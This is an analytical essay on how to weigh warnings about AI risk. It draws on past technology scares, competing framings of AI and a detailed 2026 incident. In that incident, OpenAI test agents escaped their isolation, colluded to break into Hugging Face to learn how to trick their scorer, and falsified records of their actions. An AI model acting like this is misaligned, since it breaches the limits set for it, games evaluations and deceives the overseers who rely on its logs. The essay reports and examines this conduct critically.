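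Hansen and Tickner also suggest that officials can correct over-regulation quickly. That was true of swine flu, but the saccharin label lasted 23 years, and more than a decade passed between the withdrawal of irradiated bacon and the next approvals. They argue more convincingly that shoppers lost little from restrictions on irradiated food, because clean kitchens and good hygiene could provide much of the same protection.

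### Lists of technology panics

Other writers have collected old fears about technology to cast doubt on new ones. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, a 2023 paper by Grady and Castro for the think tank the Center for Data Innovation, describes a "tech panic cycle". In this cycle, alarmists exaggerate a technology's dangers while few people know about it, and journalists and politicians then spread the fear. As people use the technology, they discover that the danger was exaggerated, and the alarmists move on to something newer. Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the phase of rising panic and advised governments to postpone laws aimed at it.

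Their historical examples are printed books, recorded sound and film. Some of the old fears were foolish. American newspapers in the 1920s blamed jazz for murder and suicide, and a physician in Heidelberg blamed it for tooth decay. But all three examples are ways of distributing words, sounds and pictures. A history of three industrial chemicals could easily be more worrying. Fear of leaded petrol, for example, also rose, peaked and faded in the 1920s, but the fuel went on poisoning people.

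Grady and Castro also dismiss some fears too readily. They say that musicians' fears of losing work to recordings were clearly unfounded by 1942, because records had not replaced live shows. Yet they report that 55.9 per cent of the music on American radio was by then recorded. Live music survived as an industry, but sound films had already put thousands of cinema musicians out of work. The musicians' alarm also led to a practical remedy, because they gained royalties by refusing to make new recordings.

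In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) finds a similar pattern of wonder, fear and then legislation in responses to technologies from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT. He argues that the resulting laws protect established companies and discourage experiments. The elevator is an odd example of needless fear, because early hoists did fall when their ropes broke. People trust modern elevators because engineers added safety brakes and inspectors check them.

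Evidence about the technology itself is more useful than a pattern in old headlines. The psychologist Amy Orben measured the link between young people's use of digital technology and their well-being before developing her theory of a "Sisyphean cycle" of technology panics. According to Future, a magazine run by an investment firm, the link she found was about as small as the link between eating potatoes and well-being. An average can hide serious harm to a minority, but anyone who doubts her result can test it with better data.

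Palladium's April 2026 essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* describes predictions since the First World War that bombing, nuclear fallout, overpopulation, pollution or global warming would destroy civilisation, and places fear of AI in the same tradition. The essay says that each prediction needs to be judged on its own reasoning, but it treats their number and similarity as a sign that something other than the evidence is producing them.

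Palladium's standard for a correct warning is very demanding. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, warned that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Palladium counts this as a failure because civilisation survived, though it concedes that such people had foreseen the bombing of cities. The war killed around 7 per cent of Europe's population, so it seems a poor example of an unfounded fear. The essay also treats the pollution predictions of the 1970s as mistaken, although it explains that wealthy countries required factories to install the equipment that cleaned up their waste. The people who predicted catastrophe may have underestimated how readily governments and engineers would respond, but the pollution was real.

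### The argument from failed alarms

These collections usually support an argument with the following steps:

1. People have predicted serious harm from many new technologies.
2. Most of those predictions were false alarms.
3. The latest prediction resembles them in whatever made them false.
4. The latest prediction is therefore probably a false alarm too.

Such predictions are common, but showing that most were false requires a fair sample, and a collection of failures is not one. If people had issued 1,000 warnings, a researcher could compile 50 failures whether 100 of the warnings were false or 900 were. Scott Alexander makes this point on his blog Astral Codex Ten in response to the argument that fears of AI are groundless because past fears of coffee were. Others can cite tobacco and global warming, where the dangers were real, but neither set of examples shows whether panics or neglected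 dangers are more common.

Alexander's charitable interpretation was that one silly scare picked at random from all past warnings would be slight evidence that warnings tend to be false. A scare that someone searched for is almost no evidence, because everybody already knew that at least one silly scare existed. He applied the same criticism to an argument he liked, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This example shows that eminent scientists can be wrong about what is impossible, but not how often they are.

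Alexander also found that the coffee story was a poor example of a false alarm. Kings had feared that coffee houses would encourage revolution, and he thinks they did contribute to revolutions in England and France.

Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno Optimism* (2019) criticises Pessimists Archive, a podcast about old fears of technology, for similar reasoning. The podcast's first episode recalls past fears of the phone, the bicycle and the novel, and raises the question of why people cannot trust their own history. People remember these fears as funny partly because the inventions turned out well, whereas an episode on asbestos, which proved harmful, would have suggested a different lesson.

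A fairer count would choose warnings without regard to how they turned out. Researchers could, for example, take every new hazard reported in a few scientific journals in 1975 and follow each one to the present. They would need to agree in advance on what counts as harm and how to classify cases where governments intervened. The result would still depend on the choice of journals.

Even an accurate false-alarm rate would help only if the new technology resembled the old ones in relevant ways. ITIF, an American think tank that opposes strict AI regulation, accepts this in *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025). It says that two centuries of mostly benign progress would be much less reassuring if AI were unlike any earlier technology, but argues that AI is not so different. Fisher and Severini (2025) think much of the dispute about whether AI will transform society comes from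 such disagreements over the history of technology, rather than from facts about AI systems. More facts about AI could still matter, since a system's abilities affect which earlier technologies it resembles.

As with the Asilomar pause, people can think a warning is probably false and still want to act on it. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) imagines government scientists who report that a new technology poses a substantial risk of enormous harm but cannot say precisely how large the risk is. He argues that policymakers should not ignore AI risks merely because the risks are uncertain in this way.

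### Nobody could have recorded an extinction

Every warning of human extinction whose date has passed must have been false or averted, because otherwise nobody would be here to check it. The historical record would therefore contain no human extinction whether humanity had faced small risks or had been extremely lucky.

If a civilisation develops 20 dangerous technologies, one after another, and each has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, it has an 82 per cent chance of surviving them all (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). If each has a 10 per cent chance, that falls to 12 per cent. An observer on another planet who saw the civilisation survive would have good evidence for the lower risk, because survival is nearly seven times as likely under it.

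It is less clear what survivors should conclude from their own survival. In a 2010 paper on what they called the "anthropic shadow", Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that people are likely to underestimate some catastrophic risks because they can only observe a past that allowed them to exist. On this view, survivors should not treat their survival as ordinary evidence that the risk is low. The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this, and one reason to side with him is that there are more likely to be survivors if the risk is low. Philosophers have not settled the matter, so survival should carry at most some weight, and less than a simple count of failed prophecies would suggest.

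People can fairly count a failed warning as a mistake if the predicted disaster would have left survivors, as the mass famines that the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s would have. They can also study smaller disasters and near misses. A technology that could kill everyone would often be capable of killing thousands first, so the absence of such accidents would be some reassurance. That absence would be less reassuring about a danger that appears only once a technology crosses some threshold.

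Sceptics disagree about nuclear weapons, the most obvious test case. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* treats them as the only technology that has posed a real existential threat, and calls today's other feared catastrophes imaginary. Palladium includes nuclear apocalypse among the failed prophecies. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 cannot settle the disagreement, which is about what such a war would have done.

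### False alarm or disaster prevented?

With less extreme dangers, people can sometimes work out what would have happened without a response. The American swine flu programme is an unusually clear case. A new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, in January 1976, and experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. Officials had vaccinated only about 40 million of some 200 million Americans when they suspended the programme that December after reports of a rare nerve disease, yet the unvaccinated did not catch swine flu. The virus did not reappear anywhere else in the world that winter either, and the vaccine could not have prevented a pandemic in countries that never used it.

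The warning about nitrites in bacon is harder to judge. Nitrites prevent botulism, a rare, often fatal food poisoning, but in the 1970s scientists found that they can form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. American regulators limited the amount of nitrite in bacon and required producers to add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound, which hinders the reaction. Within about a year, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of these chemicals. Two critics later called the episode one of the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times. But people were by then eating different bacon, so the lack of an obvious rise in cancer could not show that the old recipe had been safe.

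The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the year-2000 computer bug. To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so a computer could mistake 2000 for 1900. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1960 would subtract 60 from 00 and get −60. Engineers warned that such errors could disrupt payrolls, banks and perhaps power supplies. Estimates of worldwide spending on repairs range from about $300 billion to $600 billion, including around $100 billion in the United States. Some of the money paid for new computers that companies needed anyway.

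The year 2000 computer bug was real and caused failures where nobody had corrected it, although very little went wrong on 1 January 2000 and many people decided it had been a hoax. In 1997 a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of his tills because they crashed when customers used credit cards that expired in 2000. During the first months of 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and about 150 were wrongly told that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

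Some of the Y2K repairs may not have been worth the money. Italy, Russia and South Korea prepared much less than the United States but also had few serious problems. Many small businesses waited to see what broke, and most of them managed. The Australian economist John Quiggin took such comparisons as evidence that much of the spending had been unnecessary. Managers had an incentive to overspend, since they would take the blame for a failure but not for an unnecessary repair.

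The comparison between countries is somewhat unfair because the less prepared ones benefited from work done elsewhere. When an American company corrected a widely used program, its customers in Italy received the corrected version. Countries that started late could copy methods others had tested, and some relied less on the old, custom-built systems that were most likely to fail. Their experience is therefore better evidence that the last and most expensive checks were unnecessary than that the whole effort was.

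The warnings about the bug also differed. Some people correctly said that many uncorrected accounting and record systems would produce wrong results. Others predicted long blackouts and a breakdown of society, but they were probably wrong, since even countries that had done little about the bug still had electricity.

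## Which past dangers are warnings about AI compared to, and what does each comparison leave out?

People who warn about advanced AI compare it with dangers their audience already knows. Many of them are worried about systems nobody has built yet, so they can seldom be as specific as the engineers who warned about the year-2000 bug, who could show a manager the two-digit date that would fail. People who doubt the AI warnings choose other comparisons.

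| AI as | Danger that comes first | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | A catastrophe that crosses borders | International inspection, control of chips, deterrence |
| A race between states | A rival country gets ahead | Faster development, export controls |
| Ordinary technology | Accidents, misuse, growing inequality | Rules for particular uses, stronger defences |
| An engineering or security fault | A system fails or gets out | Testing, repairs, investigations |
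| A moral panic or advertising | Harm that companies are doing now | Existing law, limits on corporate power |

### Nuclear weapons

The 2023 extinction statement mentioned nuclear war, and less than two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated the comparison. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how he told the world to take the warning seriously because it came from the scientists who had developed the technology. OpenAI's leaders had already suggested an agency for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

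*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) examines 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Many of the writers look for something that governments could control as they control uranium. They most often choose advanced computer chips, because chips are physical objects and come from few suppliers. Other writers adapt nuclear deterrence. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", no great power would try to dominate the world with AI, because each would know that its rivals could sabotage the attempt.

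Comparing AI to nuclear weapons leaves out several differences. Unlike a bomb, which has one purpose, AI has thousands. Chips give off no radiation, so inspectors would find them harder to detect than nuclear material. A thief can copy a stolen AI model but not stolen uranium. Companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear work from early on. After Hiroshima, governments also largely agreed that the bomb was dangerous, but they haven't agreed on this about AI.

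Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful where the two cases differ. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One of the works she reviews concludes that countries will also reject an AI treaty that locks in someone else's lead. In another, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got secrets out of the wartime bomb project despite its tight security. He argues that AI developers therefore shouldn't put off safety research in the hope that secrecy will give them time for it at the end.

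This is a good defence of careful historical work, but a weaker defence of using the comparison as a warning. Someone who reads "nuclear war" in a one-sentence statement learns nothing about the Baruch Plan. Hatz also included only works that drew on a nuclear case and made recommendations about AI, so her review probably over-represents people who find the comparison useful, and it can't show how often the comparison misleads.

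### A race between states

Politicians who describe AI as a race with China are most afraid of losing that race. They tend to favour faster development, fewer rules at home and limits on the chips China can buy.

Hatz found that scholars mostly reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole but accept that one could develop in its military uses. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) tested the term against a definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, who reserved it for closely matched rivals whose competition makes them build up their forces unusually fast. The United States and China were arguably closely matched, but spending on AI did not meet the definition. That spending has grown enormously since 2021, although much of it comes from companies building commercial data centres rather than from the military build-up Wallace described.

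A race can be dangerous even if it doesn't involve weapons. According to a model that Hatz describes, the risk is particularly high when competitors are closely matched, and safety research can backfire if it encourages them to release immature systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, a system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if its developer releases it today and a 2 per cent chance if the developer waits two years. A new safety method halves both figures. If the developer would have waited but now feels safe enough to release today, the risk rises from 2 to 5 per cent.

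People who focus on the race can overlook the damage that a country's own AI systems might do to it. RAND (2026) tries to account for this damage. It divides the competition into five races, including races to develop human-level AI, to gain military power and to adopt AI throughout the economy. It argues that the value of AI will depend on how much of the benefit is left after the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, which would mean that a country could fall behind by moving too fast.

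The best argument for the race frame is that if a country slows down alone, a rival may build the same dangerous system first. That is a real difficulty, but it supports a joint agreement to slow down as much as it supports speeding up.

### Ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, compare AI with electricity and the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI may transform society but expect this to happen gradually and under human control.

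For accidents with civilian AI, they think nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons. When a reactor fails, the people who live near it suffer most, so their government has its own reasons to insist on safety. Countries never raced to build reactors the way they raced to build bombs. Companies sometimes compete by cutting corners on safety, as steamboat operators and meatpackers once did, but regulation ended many of those races by making companies pay for the harm they caused.

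Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is normal in this sense, job losses, inequality, surveillance and concentrated power are more important than catastrophe. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system does something disastrous that its makers never intended, a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no amount of measurement will show whether one is coming.

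"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks rather than trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. A model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, so the paper favours putting more effort into email filters than into training the model to refuse. It opposes restricting AI to a handful of organisations because a single leak could defeat the policy, and because many services would depend on the same few models and share their flaws.

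The essay explicitly excludes military AI, where secrecy and rivalry are likely to be strongest. It also assumes that organisations will test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. A robot that stole paperclips when someone sent it to buy them would never get a more responsible job. This argument is persuasive for clumsy systems, but less so for a system that behaves well only while people are watching, or one that does harm during the test.

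*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects don't show that AI is like past technologies, since a new kind of technology could also spread slowly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many readers accept their view of the economy but not their view of safety, and point out that the two views rest on different arguments. They also warn that governments that neglect resilience may later have to take harsher and less effective measures.

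Much of what "AI as Normal Technology" recommends, such as incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, would help even if the essay is wrong about superintelligence. The essay acknowledges that some of its recommendations, such as encouraging companies to publish their models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. The word "normal" also invites people to dismiss more risks than the essay does. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, predicts that people will misinterpret the label and notes that the essay's argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

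### Faults, misuse and the pressures behind them

Many engineers and regulators treat a dangerous AI system as they would a dangerous aircraft. They look for the fault, correct it and investigate when something goes wrong. Hatz reviews a proposal for "affirmative safety", borrowed from nuclear power regulation, that would require a developer to show in advance that certain risks are below a fixed limit. In 1925, a hospital director had asked for something stricter for leaded petrol.

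Such rules depend on what kind of thing the law takes AI to be. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, describe an "analogy trap". If lawmakers treat AI as a product, they focus on the point of sale, when its makers have already settled the design. If they treat it as an online platform, they protect individual users but struggle with effects on public debate. If they test it like a power station, they assume that engineers can list the dangers beforehand. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would instead treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, states and businesses. This makes the wider effects easier to see, but it could draw attention away from the business that built the system.

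Analysts usually sorted AI risks into misuse, where someone uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm and leave out the steps that led to it.

In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

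Zwetsloot and Dafoe call such causes structural, because they lie in the incentives and surroundings of the people involved. Their example is the European railways in 1914. Interlocking timetables forced armies to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This may have helped turn a crisis into a world war, though historians disagree about how much. The trains ran as designed, and nobody misused them. Similarly, AI that could track hidden nuclear submarines might tempt a frightened government to strike first, even if the AI worked perfectly.

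One careful person may change little when the pressure comes from competition. Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and their speed put American forces at a disadvantage, but an adversary could reason the same way. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore favour rules that bind all competitors at once, such as domestic liability laws and international treaties, though they concede that treaties are much harder to enforce.

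Early discussions of AI safety show how easily specialists can overlook competition between companies. In January 2015 researchers and technology executives met in Puerto Rico, at a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, to discuss how to make AI safe and beneficial. Their open letter and research agenda covered topics such as checking that systems work as intended, securing them against attack and keeping them under control. Neither document predicted rivalry between large companies, although OpenAI was founded that December, partly as a counterweight to Google. A research agenda for computer scientists didn't have to forecast the industry's future, and the technical problems it listed were real. But how long a company spends on those problems depends partly on what its competitors are doing.

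The categories also affect whom people blame. Some participants in a discussion of *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* felt that "accident" suggested nobody was at fault. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" sounded more like it meant that no particular person or organisation had done wrong.

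### A moral panic, or advertising

Some critics think the alarm about extinction mainly helps the companies that raise it. In the moral panics described by the sociologist Stanley Cohen, newspapers and politicians exaggerate a minor threat and blame it on an unpopular group. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* that AI reverses this pattern, because company heads and investors are spreading fear of their own products. Claiming that a product could destroy civilisation implies that it is extremely powerful, which may attract investors. Strict licensing could also keep out smaller competitors.

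Luccioni and LaCroix think the dangers that deserve attention are data centres' strain on power and water supplies, poor working conditions, surveillance and the concentration of wealth. They want companies to answer for these under existing law wherever possible. They also object to the word "AI", because it covers so many unrelated systems that people can end up protesting against a single imaginary being.

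Fisher and Severini quote the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who makes part of this argument too. He suspects that some people who warn about AI want rules that would protect them from start-ups. He and Luccioni have little else in common, so people who suspect the industry's motives don't all favor the same remedy.

The makers of leaded petrol and CFCs played down the dangers of their products for years. Anyone who thinks AI companies' warnings are self-promotion has to explain why these companies would behave so differently. Luccioni and LaCroix offer a plausible motive. But a company can profit from a true warning as well as a false one, so its motive is weak evidence of whether the danger exists. Some prominent warnings have also come from people with less to sell, such as Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google in 2023.

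Calling the fear a moral panic is harder to justify, because the term implies that concern far exceeds the actual harm. People can check this for text messaging or jazz, but not yet for a disaster that experts expect in the 2030s. Experiments on individual readers offer little support for the related claim that such fears distract people from present harms, though the claim remains largely untested in institutions.

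### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, people with each of these views had to explain the same event. OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The AI agents (models that can carry out long tasks on their own) were not supposed to have internet access. In July they got onto the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

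OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, but the incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

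METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on the same date, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them. They expected a check that OpenAI had never put in place, so the attack did not improve their scores.

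Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although they considered the agents often unreliable. OpenAI did not pay METR, but it provided free computing credits and could remove confidential information from the report. METR said the company had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. It also admitted that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some drafting and redaction decisions. METR stood by its findings, but an investigator who depends on a company's goodwill faces the kind of structural pressure that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described.

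### Lost control, bad engineering or something feral

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that its agents had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed". Nate Soares, who runs an AI risk organisation and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called it "GPT's first felony". Both interpret the incident as people losing control of the agents, and METR's findings partly support this. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. They also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated.

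But the agents were taking a hacking test and were apparently trying to pass it. Nothing in METR's main findings suggests that they were trying to seize power or hurt anyone. This is only partly reassuring, because a system can do a lot of damage while pursuing a trivial goal, as researchers who worry about misalignment have long expected.

Others saw a failure of engineering and oversight. By OpenAI's own account, one of its teams noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a security incident on 5 July did not grasp what this meant. Staff closed the security holes they knew about, and the tests resumed. The test was also badly suited to agents that rarely gave up. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident.

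Lynn Eden's idea of an organisational frame may help to explain the response on 5 July. A security team has routines for finding a hole and closing it, and those routines worked. They were less suited to noticing that the agents would look for another. Poor communication between teams could have produced the same result, and it is hard to tell from outside which explanation is right.

In the blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that the roughly 17,600 actions recovered from the attack "do not make a rogue AI". He separates what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed them to do. Luccioni and LaCroix go further and say that talk of "rogue" agents presented OpenAI's security failures as unpredictable quirks of the technology. OpenAI stood to benefit from that reading, but it also published an account of its own mistakes, including the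 signs it missed in May.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) places the incident in the history of hacking. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to measure the early internet. An error made it copy itself far too quickly, and within hours it had reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The shock led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team, which began with four part-time workers, and building a network of similar teams took about another 15 years. The essay recommends starting now on an equivalent for AI agents, and says people should welcome incidents like this one because they reveal weaknesses with little damage.

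The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some complex systems will fail however well people manage them, and he called these failures "normal accidents." He concluded that society might need to redesign or abandon such systems. The Foundation for American Innovation accepts his diagnosis but prefers to learn from the failures. Learning from failure works for something like the Morris worm, which slowed down computers, but much less well for an accident too severe to recover from. The worm also only repeated its author's instructions, while OpenAI's agents adapted their plans as they went.

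A third reading treats the agents as "feral" technology. The anthropologist Anna Tsing and her colleagues use "feral" for the unplanned effects of things people build, when those effects develop and spread beyond human control, such as pests that thrive on plantations. This reading emphasizes what happened between the agents once they could communicate, and doesn't see them as rebels or broken machines. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, was troubled by the "ecology" of agents that had gone undetected for weeks, and OpenAI's report has a section on the "ecosystem" that emerged.

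Calling the agents feral explains how developers could test each one separately and still not predict what 1,200 of them would do together, a problem the other readings can miss. The remedy would be to monitor whole populations of agents and limit how they mix. But "feral" suggests an animal that wandered off, whereas OpenAI was running these agents in its own test at the time. The word need not excuse the company, since the law often holds the keeper of a dangerous animal responsible when it escapes.

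### Responses to the incident

OpenAI's measures fit more than one of these readings. The company isolated its test systems more strictly and restricted their internet access, as an engineer would advise. It also delayed major training runs and set stricter requirements for how models behave throughout development. These two steps make more sense if the models themselves are part of the danger.

Other companies mostly treated the attack as a security problem. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, told businesses to rethink how they secure their agents. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open tools for defending software. Its members were frustrated that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models against the attackers and had turned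 to Chinese ones. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned in 2025 that restricting powerful models could leave defenders without them.

METR asked for something closer to an air crash investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for outside researchers to find out whether particular training had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. The investigation would take weeks or months and need deep access to the company.

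American officials used several frames at once. Senator Josh Hawley treated the break-in as a matter of corporate responsibility and opened an investigation of OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late September the United States and China agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents, which recalls the cold war hotline between Washington and Moscow. A few days later President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press reported was voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). None of these measures shows that the officials agreed on what went wrong, and the last two also had causes other than the break-in.

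### Did the warning shot change minds?

People who worry about AI have often hoped that a harmful but limited event would persuade governments to act before a worse one. In a 2022 essay, Soares argued that such warning shots probably wouldn't change much. His evidence was that the COVID pandemic had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments had not agreed to ban gain-of-function research. He thought this should have been an easy case compared with AI, because few people had a financial interest in the research.

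His example has since become less clear. The American funding policy of July 2026 restricts such research, but it came more than six years after the pandemic began and is far from a worldwide ban. A warning shot may therefore have a large effect after a delay, but a six-year delay could be fatal with a technology that changes every few months. The pandemic's origin is also disputed, so many people never accepted it as a warning about laboratories.

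Events in the months after the Hugging Face incident mostly support Soares. On 3 September, eight days after publishing its account of the incident, OpenAI began releasing a powerful new model to selected customers, as AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Later that month it shelved the planned public release of a successor that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Giving up a release is a real sacrifice, but OpenAI made both decisions itself and could reverse them.

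The incident did not settle the dispute between the frames, because many people on each side could say they had expected it. An event changes minds most when rival views have led people to expect different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who fear a loss of control had put the chance of such an incident by 2026 at 80 per cent, and people who see mainly security faults had put it at 60 per cent. An undecided observer's confidence in the first view should then rise only from 50 to 57 per cent.

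The incident made some narrower claims harder to defend, such as the claim that agents will act together against their instructions only in stories, or that testing a system before release is harmless in itself. People would learn more if it happened again under much better containment, because poor engineering would then explain less of it.

### Whose expertise counts?

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. That makes his warning hard to dismiss as advertising, though people can give up money for mistaken beliefs.

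His resignation reopened a dispute about whose expertise should count. Researchers inside the companies see unreleased models and know how well the safeguards work, while outsiders often learn about problems months later or not at all. METR could not have described the Hugging Face attack in such detail without going to OpenAI's offices. But Luccioni and LaCroix complain that alarm about catastrophe gives industry insiders authority over questions that the public should decide, such as how much power data centres may use.

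Fisher and Severini's point about rival views of history suggests separating the question of what present AI systems can do from the question of how far AI will transform society. Technical knowledge is essential for judging the first, but it doesn't settle the second. Hinton himself has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and said he worries because he is "mildly depressed". Fisher and Severini would therefore include more kinds of people among the experts, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe similarly wanted more historians and social scientists.

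Coxon's warning combined both kinds of claim. A legislator could check part of it by asking current and former Anthropic staff whether the company's models had evaded its controls, and what happened when someone reported it. Whether such failures could end in human extinction also depends on things that a few years in an AI laboratory would not make anyone an expert on: how companies behave under competition, how quickly governments intervene, and how well hospitals, power grids and armies cope with an attack.

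## How should a new warning about AI be weighed?

A legislator who has heard Coxon's warning has to decide what to do before anyone knows whether Coxon is right. A good procedure can show which questions the decision depends on, though no procedure can settle whether the warning is correct.

1. Restate the claim without its frame.
2. Name the mechanism that would cause the harm, and say what would count against it.
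3. Compare the case with several reference classes.
4. Ask how likely the same warning would be if the danger were unreal.
5. Compare the costs of acting and waiting.

### What exactly is the claim?

Nobody can check the statement that AI is the new atom bomb unless it is restated as a specific prediction, such as that by 2030 an AI system will escape its developer's control and keep running for a month. A useful restatement includes what would happen, by when, and how likely the speaker thinks it is. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton predicted, without much confidence, that AI would surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call his prediction a failure before 2043.

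Restating claims also shows whether two people disagree at all. For example, someone who expects AI to destroy many jobs and someone who expects it to make most people richer can both be right. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of the pairs on existential risk, 37 per cent of those on jobs and 26 per cent of those on human relationships.

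The guests disagreed about extinction and jobs mainly because they had different forecasts and beliefs about causes, so evidence could help resolve those disagreements. The argument about AI companions depended more on values and definitions. One guest did not dispute measurements showing that an AI companion had made people less lonely, but doubted that the companion offered the kind of connection that mattered. The guests all came from a single podcast, and AI models did most of the sorting, though two people checked the results for thirty speakers.

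About three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one premise that the speaker left unstated, so listeners often have to work out the mechanism themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, break one possible route to extinction into stages: an AI system does something dangerous, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, and people cannot recover. They point out that evidence for one stage doesn't automatically support the others.

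A chain of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. If an argument has six steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the previous one has, the chance of all six is 26 per cent (0.8⁶). But there may be other routes to the same disaster. If there are three independent routes, each with a 26 per cent chance, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is about 60 per cent. If all three depend on the same weak regulator, they will tend to occur together, and the combined chance will be lower.

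Someone who issues a warning should be able to say what would make them less worried. If the warning is that AI agents will cheat whenever cheating earns a higher score, researchers can give agents many easy chances to cheat and count how often they do. If no result would reduce the concern of the person who issued the warning, the test is not evidence for the warning either.

### Try more than one comparison

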